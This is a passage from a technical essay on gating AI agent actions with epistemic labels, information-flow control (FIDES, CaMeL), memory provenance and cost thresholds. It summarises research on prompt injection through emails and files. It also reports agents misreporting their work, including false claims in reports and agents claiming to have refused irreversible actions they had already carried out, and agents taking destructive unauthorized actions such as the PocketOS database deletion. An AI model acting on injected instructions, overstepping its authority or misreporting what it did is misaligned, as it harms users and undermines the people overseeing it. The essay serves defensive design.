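An agent's label for its own claim is most believable when it weakens the agent's case for acting. If an agent marks a claim "assumed" when the claim has better support than that, the result is an extra lookup. A gate can therefore accept any label that lowers confidence in a claim, but should require evidence for one that raises it. It also can't treat a missing "assumed" label as a sign that the claim is well supported, since agents often leave gaps unmentioned.

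The evidence for an "observed" or "reported" label can be a pointer to the tool result or message behind the claim. Models can probably tell fairly well when a claim is "inferred", but the label gives little indication of whether the reasoning was sound. A causal claim should count as correlational unless the agent can name a comparison that isolates the cause.

Models do better when they have the log and specific things to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and logs and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. A detector they built from the same model to check for the kinds of mistake they had identified found 87%, with fewer false alarms.

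Both versions checked another agent's work after the fact, so an agent labeling its own claims mid-task may do worse. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were false or unsupported. Among the claims that the better version let through, 3.3% were false or unsupported, so an action that depended on several of them would be more likely to rely on at least one bad claim.

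## Taking labels from the record and keeping them attached

An agent can be wrong about where a claim came from, but the software that runs its tools can keep a record because it sends every request and receives every result. It can therefore attach a label to a value before the model reads it, keep the label attached when later steps use the value, and check the label before an action runs.

Security researchers have already built such systems, mainly to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Their method, called information-flow control, labels data with who could have written it and who may read it. An epistemic status label has to show more than that, but software could attach and check it in much the same way.

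### One value's path through FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. One of their examples is an office assistant that has to summarize the user's top three emails and send the summary over Slack. The text of an email goes through these steps:

1. The email tool returns the message. Software wrapped around the tool labels each field separately. It labels the text "untrusted", because anyone can write an email, and lists the sender and recipients as permitted readers.
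2. So far the conversation contains only trusted material, such as the user's request. Adding the email's text would change that, so FIDES stores the text in a variable. The model that plans the work sees only the variable's name.
3. The planning model requests a summary from a second model, which has no tools. The summary goes into another variable and inherits the label of the text.
4. The planning model generates a call that sends this summary over Slack. Before the call runs, FIDES can check that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from a trusted conversation, and that every recipient is a permitted reader. The message itself may be untrusted.

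When a step combines two pieces of data, FIDES computes the result's label with an operation called a join, written ⊔. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). The result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one email and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. *SPA* (2026) applies a similar rule, but also treats a step's result as untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the step ran, even when the step's inputs were trusted.

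If the planning model reads the email's text directly, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks actions that require a trusted conversation. When a task depends on what the emails say, the planning model can instead have the second model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. A single yes or no is too short to contain a hidden instruction, so a policy can let the planning model read it.

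This makes sense as protection against hidden instructions, but it doesn't protect against mistakes. Whether only staging used the PocketOS volume was also a yes-or-no question, and the agent destroyed the database because it got the answer wrong.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is stricter. It also hides untrusted data from the planning model, but its plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs it and tracks the origin of each value, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026).

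A fixed plan suits a task like paying a known bill, but it is awkward for work like debugging, where each result determines the next step, because the plan has to cover every possibility in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to operate a computer, and the plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for simpler office-style tasks.

### The cost in completed tasks

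Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

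Averaged over the four groups, the task completion rate fell from 84% without labels to 50% with FIDES. But FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark, while 152 succeeded against the agent without labels. Part of the drop in completion came from the model, which sometimes confused variable names. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 replaced GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

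Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES does not let the contents of an untrusted file determine a payment. A gate that used epistemic status labels would have the same difficulty with an invoice, because the amount due is only "reported", and someone would have to decide when a report is good enough to act on.

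CaMeL's drawbacks were at least as large. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate without them. In a different set of tests, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run.

Both papers present successors to CaMeL that lose much less. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Agent-Sentry completed 95.1% of tasks in 4.3 seconds per run but blocked 94.3% of attacks, compared with CaMeL's 99.3%. It is fast partly because it uses a language model on only about 3% of tool calls.

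Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to agents with labels because it lets agents without labels act without restriction, whereas in practice a person often has to approve their consequential actions. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents could finish without approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent without labels finished 24.3%, one with basic labels finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%.

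Prudentia does better because the planning model can see the labels and policies and plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This seems a good way to handle "reported" claims generally, since a person who knows the source can often settle many claims at once.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents lose less usefulness when developers assign sensitive tools to specific agents, so that what other agents read doesn't restrict those tools.

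### What software can and cannot label

Record-based labels work best for values that software can copy or compare, such as a volume's ID and status in a database. *PACE* (2026) applies this idea to tool calls. The host program, which runs outside the model's control, compares each argument with values it has already recorded. If nothing matches, it creates a new entry with no earlier origin, which would reveal an ID that the agent made up. PACE also takes permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so an agent can't give itself permission by claiming to have it.

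Free text is much harder to label. When a model writes "this volume is disposable", software can list everything the model had read but can't identify which parts it used. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* notes that values lose their labels once they enter the model's conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how to choose which parts of a conversation to label separately as one of the field's open problems.

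The cautious approach gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation. This would soon make epistemic status labels useless, because after a long session every conclusion would get the weakest label of anything the agent had read, including unrelated files. Researchers call this label creep. *Sightline* (2026) reduces it by estimating which inputs actually flow into each tool call and keeping only their labels. In its tests on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with, and a policy using its labels still blocked all 34 attack calls.

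Even a perfect record of what influenced a conclusion would not show that the conclusion follows. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, in one of FIDES's banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the subject lines, which FIDES had hidden. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject lines. Every label was correct and no policy was violated, but the agent's inference was poorly supported.

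A claim can also be labeled trusted without any evidence to support it. In FIDES, a model's reply inherits the label of what the model has read, so if all of that is trusted, any guess the model makes is labeled trusted too. The PocketOS agent was working with its user's request and the company's own files. If a system like FIDES had labeled those as trusted, it would have given the agent's guess about staging the same label, and the policy could have allowed the deletion.

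Kolluri and colleagues write that labels can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but can't rule out hallucinations or misunderstandings. Software that assigns epistemic status labels therefore has to keep "assumed" as the default for anything a model wrote, even if everything the model had read was reliable.

### Whether a tool's answer is an observation

A system that follows this rule can still go wrong if the model's statement arrives through a tool. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that common agent software makes this mistake by design, because it adds every tool result to the conversation in the same way, whether the tool looked something up or returned another model's opinion. One of their examples is the pneumonia diagnosis that became an "observation".

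They treat the justification for a claim as a set of observations plus the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step can strengthen the justification only by adding an observation or a rule whose correctness somebody has independently established, such as a mathematical derivation. Sending the claim through a tool adds neither, so it doesn't strengthen the justification.

They then state a theorem with three assumptions:

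- The software treats statements from agents and from tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
- Statements from models can affect how firmly the system allows a claim to be asserted.

Suppose an agent sends a claim to a tool that contains a second model, and the second model agrees. The software records the agreement as an observation and raises the claim's status. It now treats one model's guess as evidence for another's, though no one has checked the claim against the world. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that such circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions, and that better models can't remove it.

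The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because software that accepts every tool result as an observation also accepts guesses. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the problem goes away if the software distinguishes between kinds of tool. They propose three kinds: observers, such as sensors and database queries; computations, such as sorting; and generators, such as language models. Only the first two may supply observations. The "inevitable" problem is therefore a design error that engineers can fix. Romanchuk and Bondar report no experiments and do not measure how often the error causes harm.

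Romanchuk and Bondar also treat a generator's output as weak evidence in every case, which goes too far. Suppose a model reads configuration files and classifies storage volumes as live or disposable. In tests, it correctly identified 95% of live volumes and 90% of disposable ones. If half of all volumes are live, a volume the model calls live has about a 90% chance of being live (0.475 / 0.525), which is a good reason to leave it alone. But about 5% of the volumes it calls disposable are live (0.025 / 0.475), which is far too many for an agent that deletes them. The model's answer is evidence with a known error rate, although it isn't an observation.

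Such figures are useful only if the second model adds something, since models that share mistakes will often agree anyway. The check is no longer circular if the second model has new evidence. For example, the detector that Yang and colleagues built could compare an agent's statements with the session logs.

Sorting tools into three kinds is also too coarse. A database query is an observer, but the row it returns may contain a summary that an agent wrote last week. A subagent is a generator, but its report may be based on a real lookup. Each value should therefore have its own label, as in FIDES, where one email can have trusted and untrusted fields. A subagent should return a pointer to its lookup with its report, so that a gate can read the original result.

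### When an observation settles permission

An agent can observe something correctly and still not know whether it is allowed to act. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, give an exact test for this. Let *S* be the state of the world, including who currently has permission for what, and let *O*(*S*) be what the agent can observe of it. For a requested action *a*, let *Y*(*S*, *a*) be 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if it is not. The observation is "authority-sufficient" if some rule *d* always gets the answer right from the observation alone:

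*d*(*O*(*S*), *a*) = *Y*(*S*, *a*) for every state *S* under consideration.

Such a rule exists if and only if all states that look the same to the agent require the same answer. Jiao and colleagues set much the same condition for admissible claims, while here it applies to permission.

Their example is a configuration file that two agents wrote together. Each agent has permission to change only certain parts. If someone swaps the two agents' permissions, the file stays the same, but publishing it may change from allowed to forbidden, so anyone who sees only the file can do no better than guess whether publishing it is allowed.

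The token at PocketOS fails this test, because observing that a token works shows only what the system will allow, not what the token's owner has permitted. If Crane had meant this token for deleting volumes as well as for managing web domains, the agent would have found the same string in the same file, and Railway would still have accepted it.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 32 cases per condition, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models solved none of the cases when they had only the version history of the files, even when they could also refer to the candidate versions. They solved all 32 when they received records of who had permission, whether the records were raw or arranged in labeled fields.

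A second experiment found that the format could have a large effect, but the direction varied by model. In eight cases where publishing was forbidden, DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed publishing in all eight with raw records and in none with labeled fields. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed it in one case with raw records and in six with labeled fields. Giving a model labeled fields therefore does not ensure that it will respect the labels.

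The researchers then ran the proposals made with labeled fields through a gate that checked current permissions. The gate blocked all six unsafe proposals and carried out all 12 valid ones. In four other cases, publishing was allowed but the model had made no valid request, and a gate can't supply one.

The gate has to check at the moment of the action, because permissions can change while an agent is working. In 24 further runs, Li and colleagues changed a permission during the agent's task. Their systems blocked the planned publication every time the change affected it, and let it go ahead every time the change did not.

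### How labels get lost

Software can keep a label on a value while the value stays in a variable or database. Once the value appears in prose, a summary may drop the label, as happened with the doubts about Curveball.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, July 2026) measured how much such a loss affects decisions. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with proper authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. A model approved or refused each request after reading a short note. One version of the note was marked "(UNVERIFIED)" and said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorized. Another said only that the action was authorized. The table shows approval percentages for five of the 11 models.

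| Approving model | No mention of authorization | Marked unverified | "Authorized", no marking | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the marking and the attribution raised Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate from 9% to 98%. The models treated an unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything once authorization was mentioned, even when the note labeled it unverified, so a label in the text did not prevent approval.

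Hu then tested whether ordinary software loses such markings. Five models compressed 50 notes each for storage in memory. Mistral-7B lost the unverified status in 36% of its notes and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%, with the other three in between. Summarizers lost it in 10% to 13% of their outputs. Two stronger models judged the outputs by meaning, so expressing the doubt in other words did not count as a loss.

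In a full chain, one model summarized the notes, a second compressed them for memory and a third decided. Approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% with the marking in place to 57–81% after the chain, depending on the third model. However, the marking had mostly made the models more cautious about all requests. With it in place, they also refused 47% to 100% of the harmless ones, and after the chain they refused none of those.

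When Hu used a better summarizer, it kept the wording about status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two models tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorization as a fact and put the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A reader can easily miss what the second sentence refers to.

Telling the approving model to accept only verified authorization did not reliably help either. It removed the effect for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B but increased it for a smaller Qwen model. With this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of harmless requests marked as verified.

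Nine of the eleven models in Hu's study were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, are lightweight models. The exact rates may therefore be a poor guide to current frontier models.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models have similar problems. *Manufactured Confidence* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that controls access to a computer system. It wrongly granted 0% of requests when its memory described Alice as "probably" an administrator, but 81% when the word was "reportedly", the same rate as for a flat statement. In 18 of 19 explanations, it noted that the evidence was weak but still granted access. Hu found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, which approved 87% of risky requests marked "requester-reported" and 16% of those marked "unverified". The label "reported" is therefore a poor warning when only a model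 reads it.

The same paper shows that a true statement can become harmful without anyone making a mistake. Alice was once an administrator, and two memory products stored this as a plain fact. Her access was later revoked in a conversation that the products never processed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the revocation came up in the same conversation, both products updated the record and the agent granted none of her requests.

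Adding a note that the record was unverified helped only some models. Explicitly telling the agents not to trust the record stopped the wrong approvals, but they then passed every request to a human, even when the record was correct. When the agents could also look Alice up in a reliable directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time.

### Binding the label to the claim

Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the specific claim. That data has to be kept outside the text that models rewrite, because a structured format alone doesn't reliably preserve the status. When Hu put the status in a JSON field (a standard data format) and had models summarize the whole text, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in at least 85% of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 10%. When Hu wrote the status in ordinary prose instead, Llama always preserved it and Qwen did so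 in at most a quarter of cases.

For the scope claim at PocketOS, such a record might look like this:

| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Only staging uses this volume | Agent |
| Subject | The volume's ID | Agent, checked by software against the tool call |
| Label | Assumed | Software |
| Evidence | None | Software, from the log |
| Time of evidence | None | Software |
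| Depends on | No recorded claims | Agent and software |

Several memory systems already do something similar. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a system that stores each claim's source and whether the system may treat the claim as fact, which improved results on two tests of long-term memory. Veracium, the memory library in *Ground Truth First* (2026), never lets an agent assert as fact something supported only by third-party text. It either omits such text or shows it in a separate block as an unverified claim.

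A record should also lead back to the original evidence, in case a summary left out something important. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, link each summary to a log that can't be changed. Their agent answers from the summaries when they are sufficient and otherwise consults the log. It answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 87.3% for an agent that always used the full log, and it read 54% less text.

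The "depends on" field is important because a stored label can later become wrong. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on a model, and the model depends on a signing key. Weeks later, someone mentions that the key has been revoked, but doesn't mention the library. The library should now fail the check, but it is still recorded as "passed".

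With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items whose support had failed in this way. Reasoning harder would not have helped in most cases. When the retrieved text contained nothing about the failure, the agent could not tell a valid record from an outdated one.

The researchers' solution, Tether, adds a field to each record listing what the result depends on. Before the agent reads a record, software follows these dependencies through the whole memory. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the software changes "passed" to "not established", and the agent has to check again. This reduced unsafe publications from 62% to 0.3%, and the agent made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Canceling every stored result after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

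Unsafe publications rose to 2.6% when the researchers gave the agent the linked records and left it to draw its own conclusions, instead of having software apply the links.

Tether's weakness is that it relies on a language model to write the links. The model did this almost perfectly when the dependency and the test result appeared in the same conversation. When they appeared in separate conversations, it missed some links, and unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The agent published one of 370 failing items with a complete chain of links, and 40 of 81 with a missing link. Where dependencies are already available as data, such as a software package's list of the libraries it needs, software should record them directly.

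A gate that uses such records doesn't need to interpret the agent's latest summary. Before a deletion, it can look up the volume by ID in the records.

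## Deciding which label permits which action

Once a gate has found the label on a claim, whether the agent may take an action depends on how often claims with that label are true and how much damage the action would do if the claim were false.

### The threshold

Suppose an action helps if a claim is true and does harm if the claim is false. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Let *B* be the gain from acting rightly, compared with doing nothing, and *L* the loss from acting wrongly, also compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and doing nothing is worth zero. The agent should therefore act only if

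*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding on treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that the rule goes wrong if the same outcome is counted in both the probability and the gain. Developers could make this mistake with agents. If *p* is the chance that a restart will clear an error, *B* has to be the full value of clearing it, because *p* already accounts for restarts that fail.

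The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. Suppose a test server has stopped responding, and restarting it saves ten minutes if the agent is right about the cause and wastes two if it is wrong. The threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. Now suppose the agent wants to delete a storage volume, which saves an hour of tidying if the volume is disposable but causes 32 hours of recovery work if it is live. The threshold is 32/33, or about 97%. If nobody could recover the data and the loss were 1,000 times the gain, the threshold would be 99.9%.

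To use the rule, a gate needs data on how often claims with each label are true. The figures below are invented, but a developer could measure real ones. If claims with a given label are true with probability *p*, the label justifies an action as long as *L*/*B* is below *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Label | Share of claims that are true | Highest *L*/*B* it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 98% | 49 |
| Inferred | 85% | 5.7 |
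| Correlational | 50% | 1 |

A correlational claim is therefore enough to justify restarting the test server but far too weak to justify deleting the volume. Even an observed claim is too weak if the harm from a mistake would be more than 49 times the benefit of the action, as it would be for many permanent deletions.

### Why software should apply the threshold

A developer could instead tell the model how bad a mistake would be and let it decide whether to act. Experiments with question answering suggest this works badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With the highest penalty, 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost every question, even on a very hard exam.

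The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hard exam, this improved the scores of all ten models under high penalties. But every score was still below zero, and a model that never answered would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was far too high, so even a correctly applied threshold let through too many wrong answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that how often small open models abstained depended on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Frontier models in an earlier study abstained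 more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they, like the small models, would have done better by never answering.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, after correcting the model's confidence using questions with known answers. This guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through. But a correction based on one set of questions worked less well on another, and at a threshold of 75% the model did worse than with the simple "I abstain" line. Each label's accuracy therefore has to be measured on the kind of work the gate will control.

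The decision also has to come before the action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier models and found that some agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused them.

### A table of permissions

A gate could calculate a threshold for every action, but a fixed table is easier to inspect. The one below has four outcomes:

- Allow: the action runs.
- Check first: the gate holds the action until a read-only lookup has settled the claim.
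- Ask: the gate holds the action until the user has settled the claim.
- Block: the gate rejects the request, and the agent needs new evidence before it can try again.

| Action | *L*/*B* | Observed | Reported | Inferred | Correlational | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file or look up a record | Near 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Restart a test server | 0.2 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Check first |
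| Restart a live server | 5 | Allow | Check first | Allow | Check first | Ask |
| Send a message to a customer | 20 | Allow | Check first | Check first | Ask | Ask |
| Delete a volume that has a backup | 32 | Allow | Check first | Check first | Block | Block |
| Delete a volume that has no backup | 1,000 | Ask | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The ratios are only examples, and a company would have to choose its own. The table's rules for reported and assumed claims are cautious because the accuracy of these claims varies so much. A report from the person who set up the server may be nearly certain, while an assumption may be a blind guess. When an action depends on several claims, the strictest outcome applies. The user's request also has to cover the action, whatever the labels on the facts.

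Some published gates work in a similar way. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. An action goes to review if evidence is missing or no rule covers it. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, the gate denies it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a version of "check first". When a coding agent tries to commit to something too early, the software postpones the action and tells the agent which evidence is missing. It does this up to three times for the same target.

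Requiring evidence before destructive actions can prevent a lot of damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One gate blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. With two models, this reduced damage to correct work by about 72%. Many of the agents still accepted the false accusation, but the gate often stopped them from acting on it.

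### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a lookup always gives the right answer and costs *c*. If the claim is too weak to act on, the lookup gives the agent a chance *p* of gaining *B*. If the claim is strong enough to act on, the lookup removes a chance 1 − *p* of losing *L*. The lookup is therefore worth making when

*c*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

For the volume with a backup, *B* is 60 minutes and *L* is 1,920 minutes. If a lookup takes one minute, it is worth making whenever the claim is between 1.7% and 99.95% likely to be true. This range includes observed claims, even though they are above the threshold, because a 2% chance of losing 1,920 minutes is an average loss of 38 minutes. "Allow" in that row of the table therefore assumes that no quick, independent lookup remains. Repeating a lookup already made would detect a change since then, but not a fault in the tool.

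A real lookup can fail to confirm a true claim or can confirm a false one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the general formula for medical tests, which allows for both errors. Suppose a one-minute lookup confirms 99% of true claims but also 10% of false ones. For the same deletion, the lookup is worth making only if the claim is between 77% and 99.9% likely to be true. Confirmation raises the probability of an inferred claim from 85% to about 98%, which is enough for the deletion. It raises the probability of a correlational claim from 50% to about 91%, which is not enough, so the lookup would waste time unless the agent planned another. This is a reason to block a deletion that rests on a correlation, instead of sending the agent to do one more lookup.

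Two such lookups would raise the correlational claim to 99%, but only if their errors were independent. Two dashboards that read the same stale data would tend to be wrong together. Böttcher and Felder also show that the order of the tests affects only the expected cost, so it makes sense to start with a cheap lookup that is likely to rule the action out.

Asking the user is another kind of check, but it takes up a person's time. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a calendar entry and compared it with two cut-offs, which users could change. It did nothing below the lower cut-off, asked the user between the two, and went ahead above the higher one.

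If a question takes the user five minutes to answer, asking about the volume is worthwhile at any probability from 8% to 99.7%. Asking about the test server is never worthwhile, because even a perfect answer would save less than five minutes on average. If the gate required the question anyway, users would learn to click "yes" without reading.

An agent could also learn these trade-offs from experience. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, divide an agent's moves into asking, searching, acting reversibly and committing irreversibly. They saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks, tried every available kind of move from each one and recorded what happened. They then trained a small model to choose among them, weighing success against the burden of the interaction and the risk of an unauthorized irreversible action.

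The trained model improved results for three small agents. But the agents later took unauthorized irreversible actions in 3% to 5% of runs, whichever kind of move they made first. The comparison is rough because an irreversible move was available at only about a fifth of the decision points. Still, it suggests that asking one question or running one search helps little if nothing restrains the agent afterwards, so a gate should check every consequential action separately.

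### What mislabelling does

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 600 are observed, 300 inferred and 100 correlational, with the accuracies given earlier. Suppose it also mislabels a fifth of the inferred and correlational claims as "observed", a rate assumed here to show the effect of mislabeling.

| Claims labeled "observed" | Number | True |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 600 | 588 |
| Inferred | 60 | 51 |
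| Correlational | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 680 | 649 (95.4%) |

The label's accuracy has fallen from 98% to 95.4%, below the 97% threshold for an action whose *L* is 32 times *B*. Suppose each claim decides one deletion that gains an hour if the claim is true and loses 32 hours if it is false. With correct labels, the gate allows 600 deletions, for a net gain of 204 hours (588 − 12 × 32). With the mislabelling, it allows 680, for a net loss of 343 hours (649 − 31 × 32). The gate would break even if the agent mislabelled about 7.5% of the weaker claims.

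Real mislabelling may be more common for actions that the gate would otherwise block, because those are the cases where an agent could gain from a false label. A false label on a test server restart makes no difference if the gate would have allowed the restart anyway.

Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 claims are used to decide deletions, of which 30 are labeled "observed", 15 "inferred" and 5 "correlational". The gate allows a deletion only if the claim behind it is labeled "observed".

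| Mislabelling | Weaker claims mislabelled | Deletions allowed | Expected wrong deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 400 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Random | 80 of 400 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Only where the gate would block a deletion | 20 of 400 | 50 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the agent mislabels a quarter as many claims as in the random case but causes more than three times as many wrong deletions. An audit of the whole log could easily miss the problem, because about 603 of the 620 claims labeled "observed" would be true, and that 97.3% is above the threshold. Among the 50 used to decide deletions, only 89% would be true. Developers therefore need to measure a label's accuracy separately for each type of action, particularly those the gate restricts most.

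### When an act is licensed

Developers often won't have the probabilities that the threshold depends on. The standard that the PocketOS agent failed to meet, from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, doesn't require them. It permits an act only if, for every claim behind the act, the agent has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled the question or authorized the act anyway, or the agent has disclosed its doubt while the act can still be undone.

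American law has a similar rule for people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent who should realize that an instruction could be read in conflicting ways is ordinarily not authorized to act on it.

A claim counts as seen if it is labeled "observed" or if it is inferred with certainty from observed premises. A correlational or assumed claim qualifies only if the user confirms it. This standard is stricter than the threshold because the agent has to look or ask however unlikely the problem is. The difference matters little in practice for permanent acts, since a quick lookup is worth making at almost any probability. For restarting a test server, the standard would be excessive unless it let the agent act first and mention its doubt afterwards.

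The researchers tested how agents behave when a claim is open or false. In one set of tasks, the user asked for an action that could not be undone, such as canceling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
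|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the researchers asked separately how many reservations there were, most agents gave the correct count, including many of the earlier ones that had canceled the first reservation. Agents that opened the second record rarely acted, while about three quarters of those that didn't open it acted. At a higher reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 95% of runs, up from 8%, and acted in 3%, down from 95%.

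The researchers also prove that when a lookup returns the same thing for one reservation as for two, any added check that brings in no new information must reduce action equally in both cases. Requiring the agent to check first doesn't help with such a tool, so either the gate has to get the answer from the user or the developer has to fix the tool.

A user's false statement about the facts sometimes made agents less likely to go ahead and sometimes more likely. In another set of tasks, a user asked an agent to delete a folder, and the record showed one item in it. Across 27 agents and 16 tasks, 67% of runs went ahead when the user said nothing about the contents. Only 28% did when the user wrongly said the folder was empty, apparently because the agents compared the statement with the record. But when a user wrongly said there was only one matching reservation, the share of runs that went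 ahead rose from 65% to 78%, even though the search had reported two. A gate should therefore compare a "reported" claim with the log before giving it any weight.

The researchers gave 13 earlier agents a version of the task in which the act could be undone. Agents that had previously held back acted more often, but most agents rarely told the user about the other reservation. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search showed a count of two, 11 mentioned the other reservation in half or fewer of the runs in which they acted. If permission depends on disclosure, the software, not the agent, should notify the user.

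A more realistic test used simulated customer service for a shop. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, and the lookup returned that customer first. The 13 earlier agents in this test changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

Showing the agents both accounts reduced these errors, but when the simulated user knew their own street address, the agents revealed the other customer's details in 30% of conversations. A lookup can therefore expose private information as well as take time. The best solution was a lookup that asked for the street and returned an account only if the street matched. It prevented both problems, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as with only one customer. This works only if the user knows the address and gives it truthfully.

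### Labelling before acting

The timing of a label can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 frontier models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

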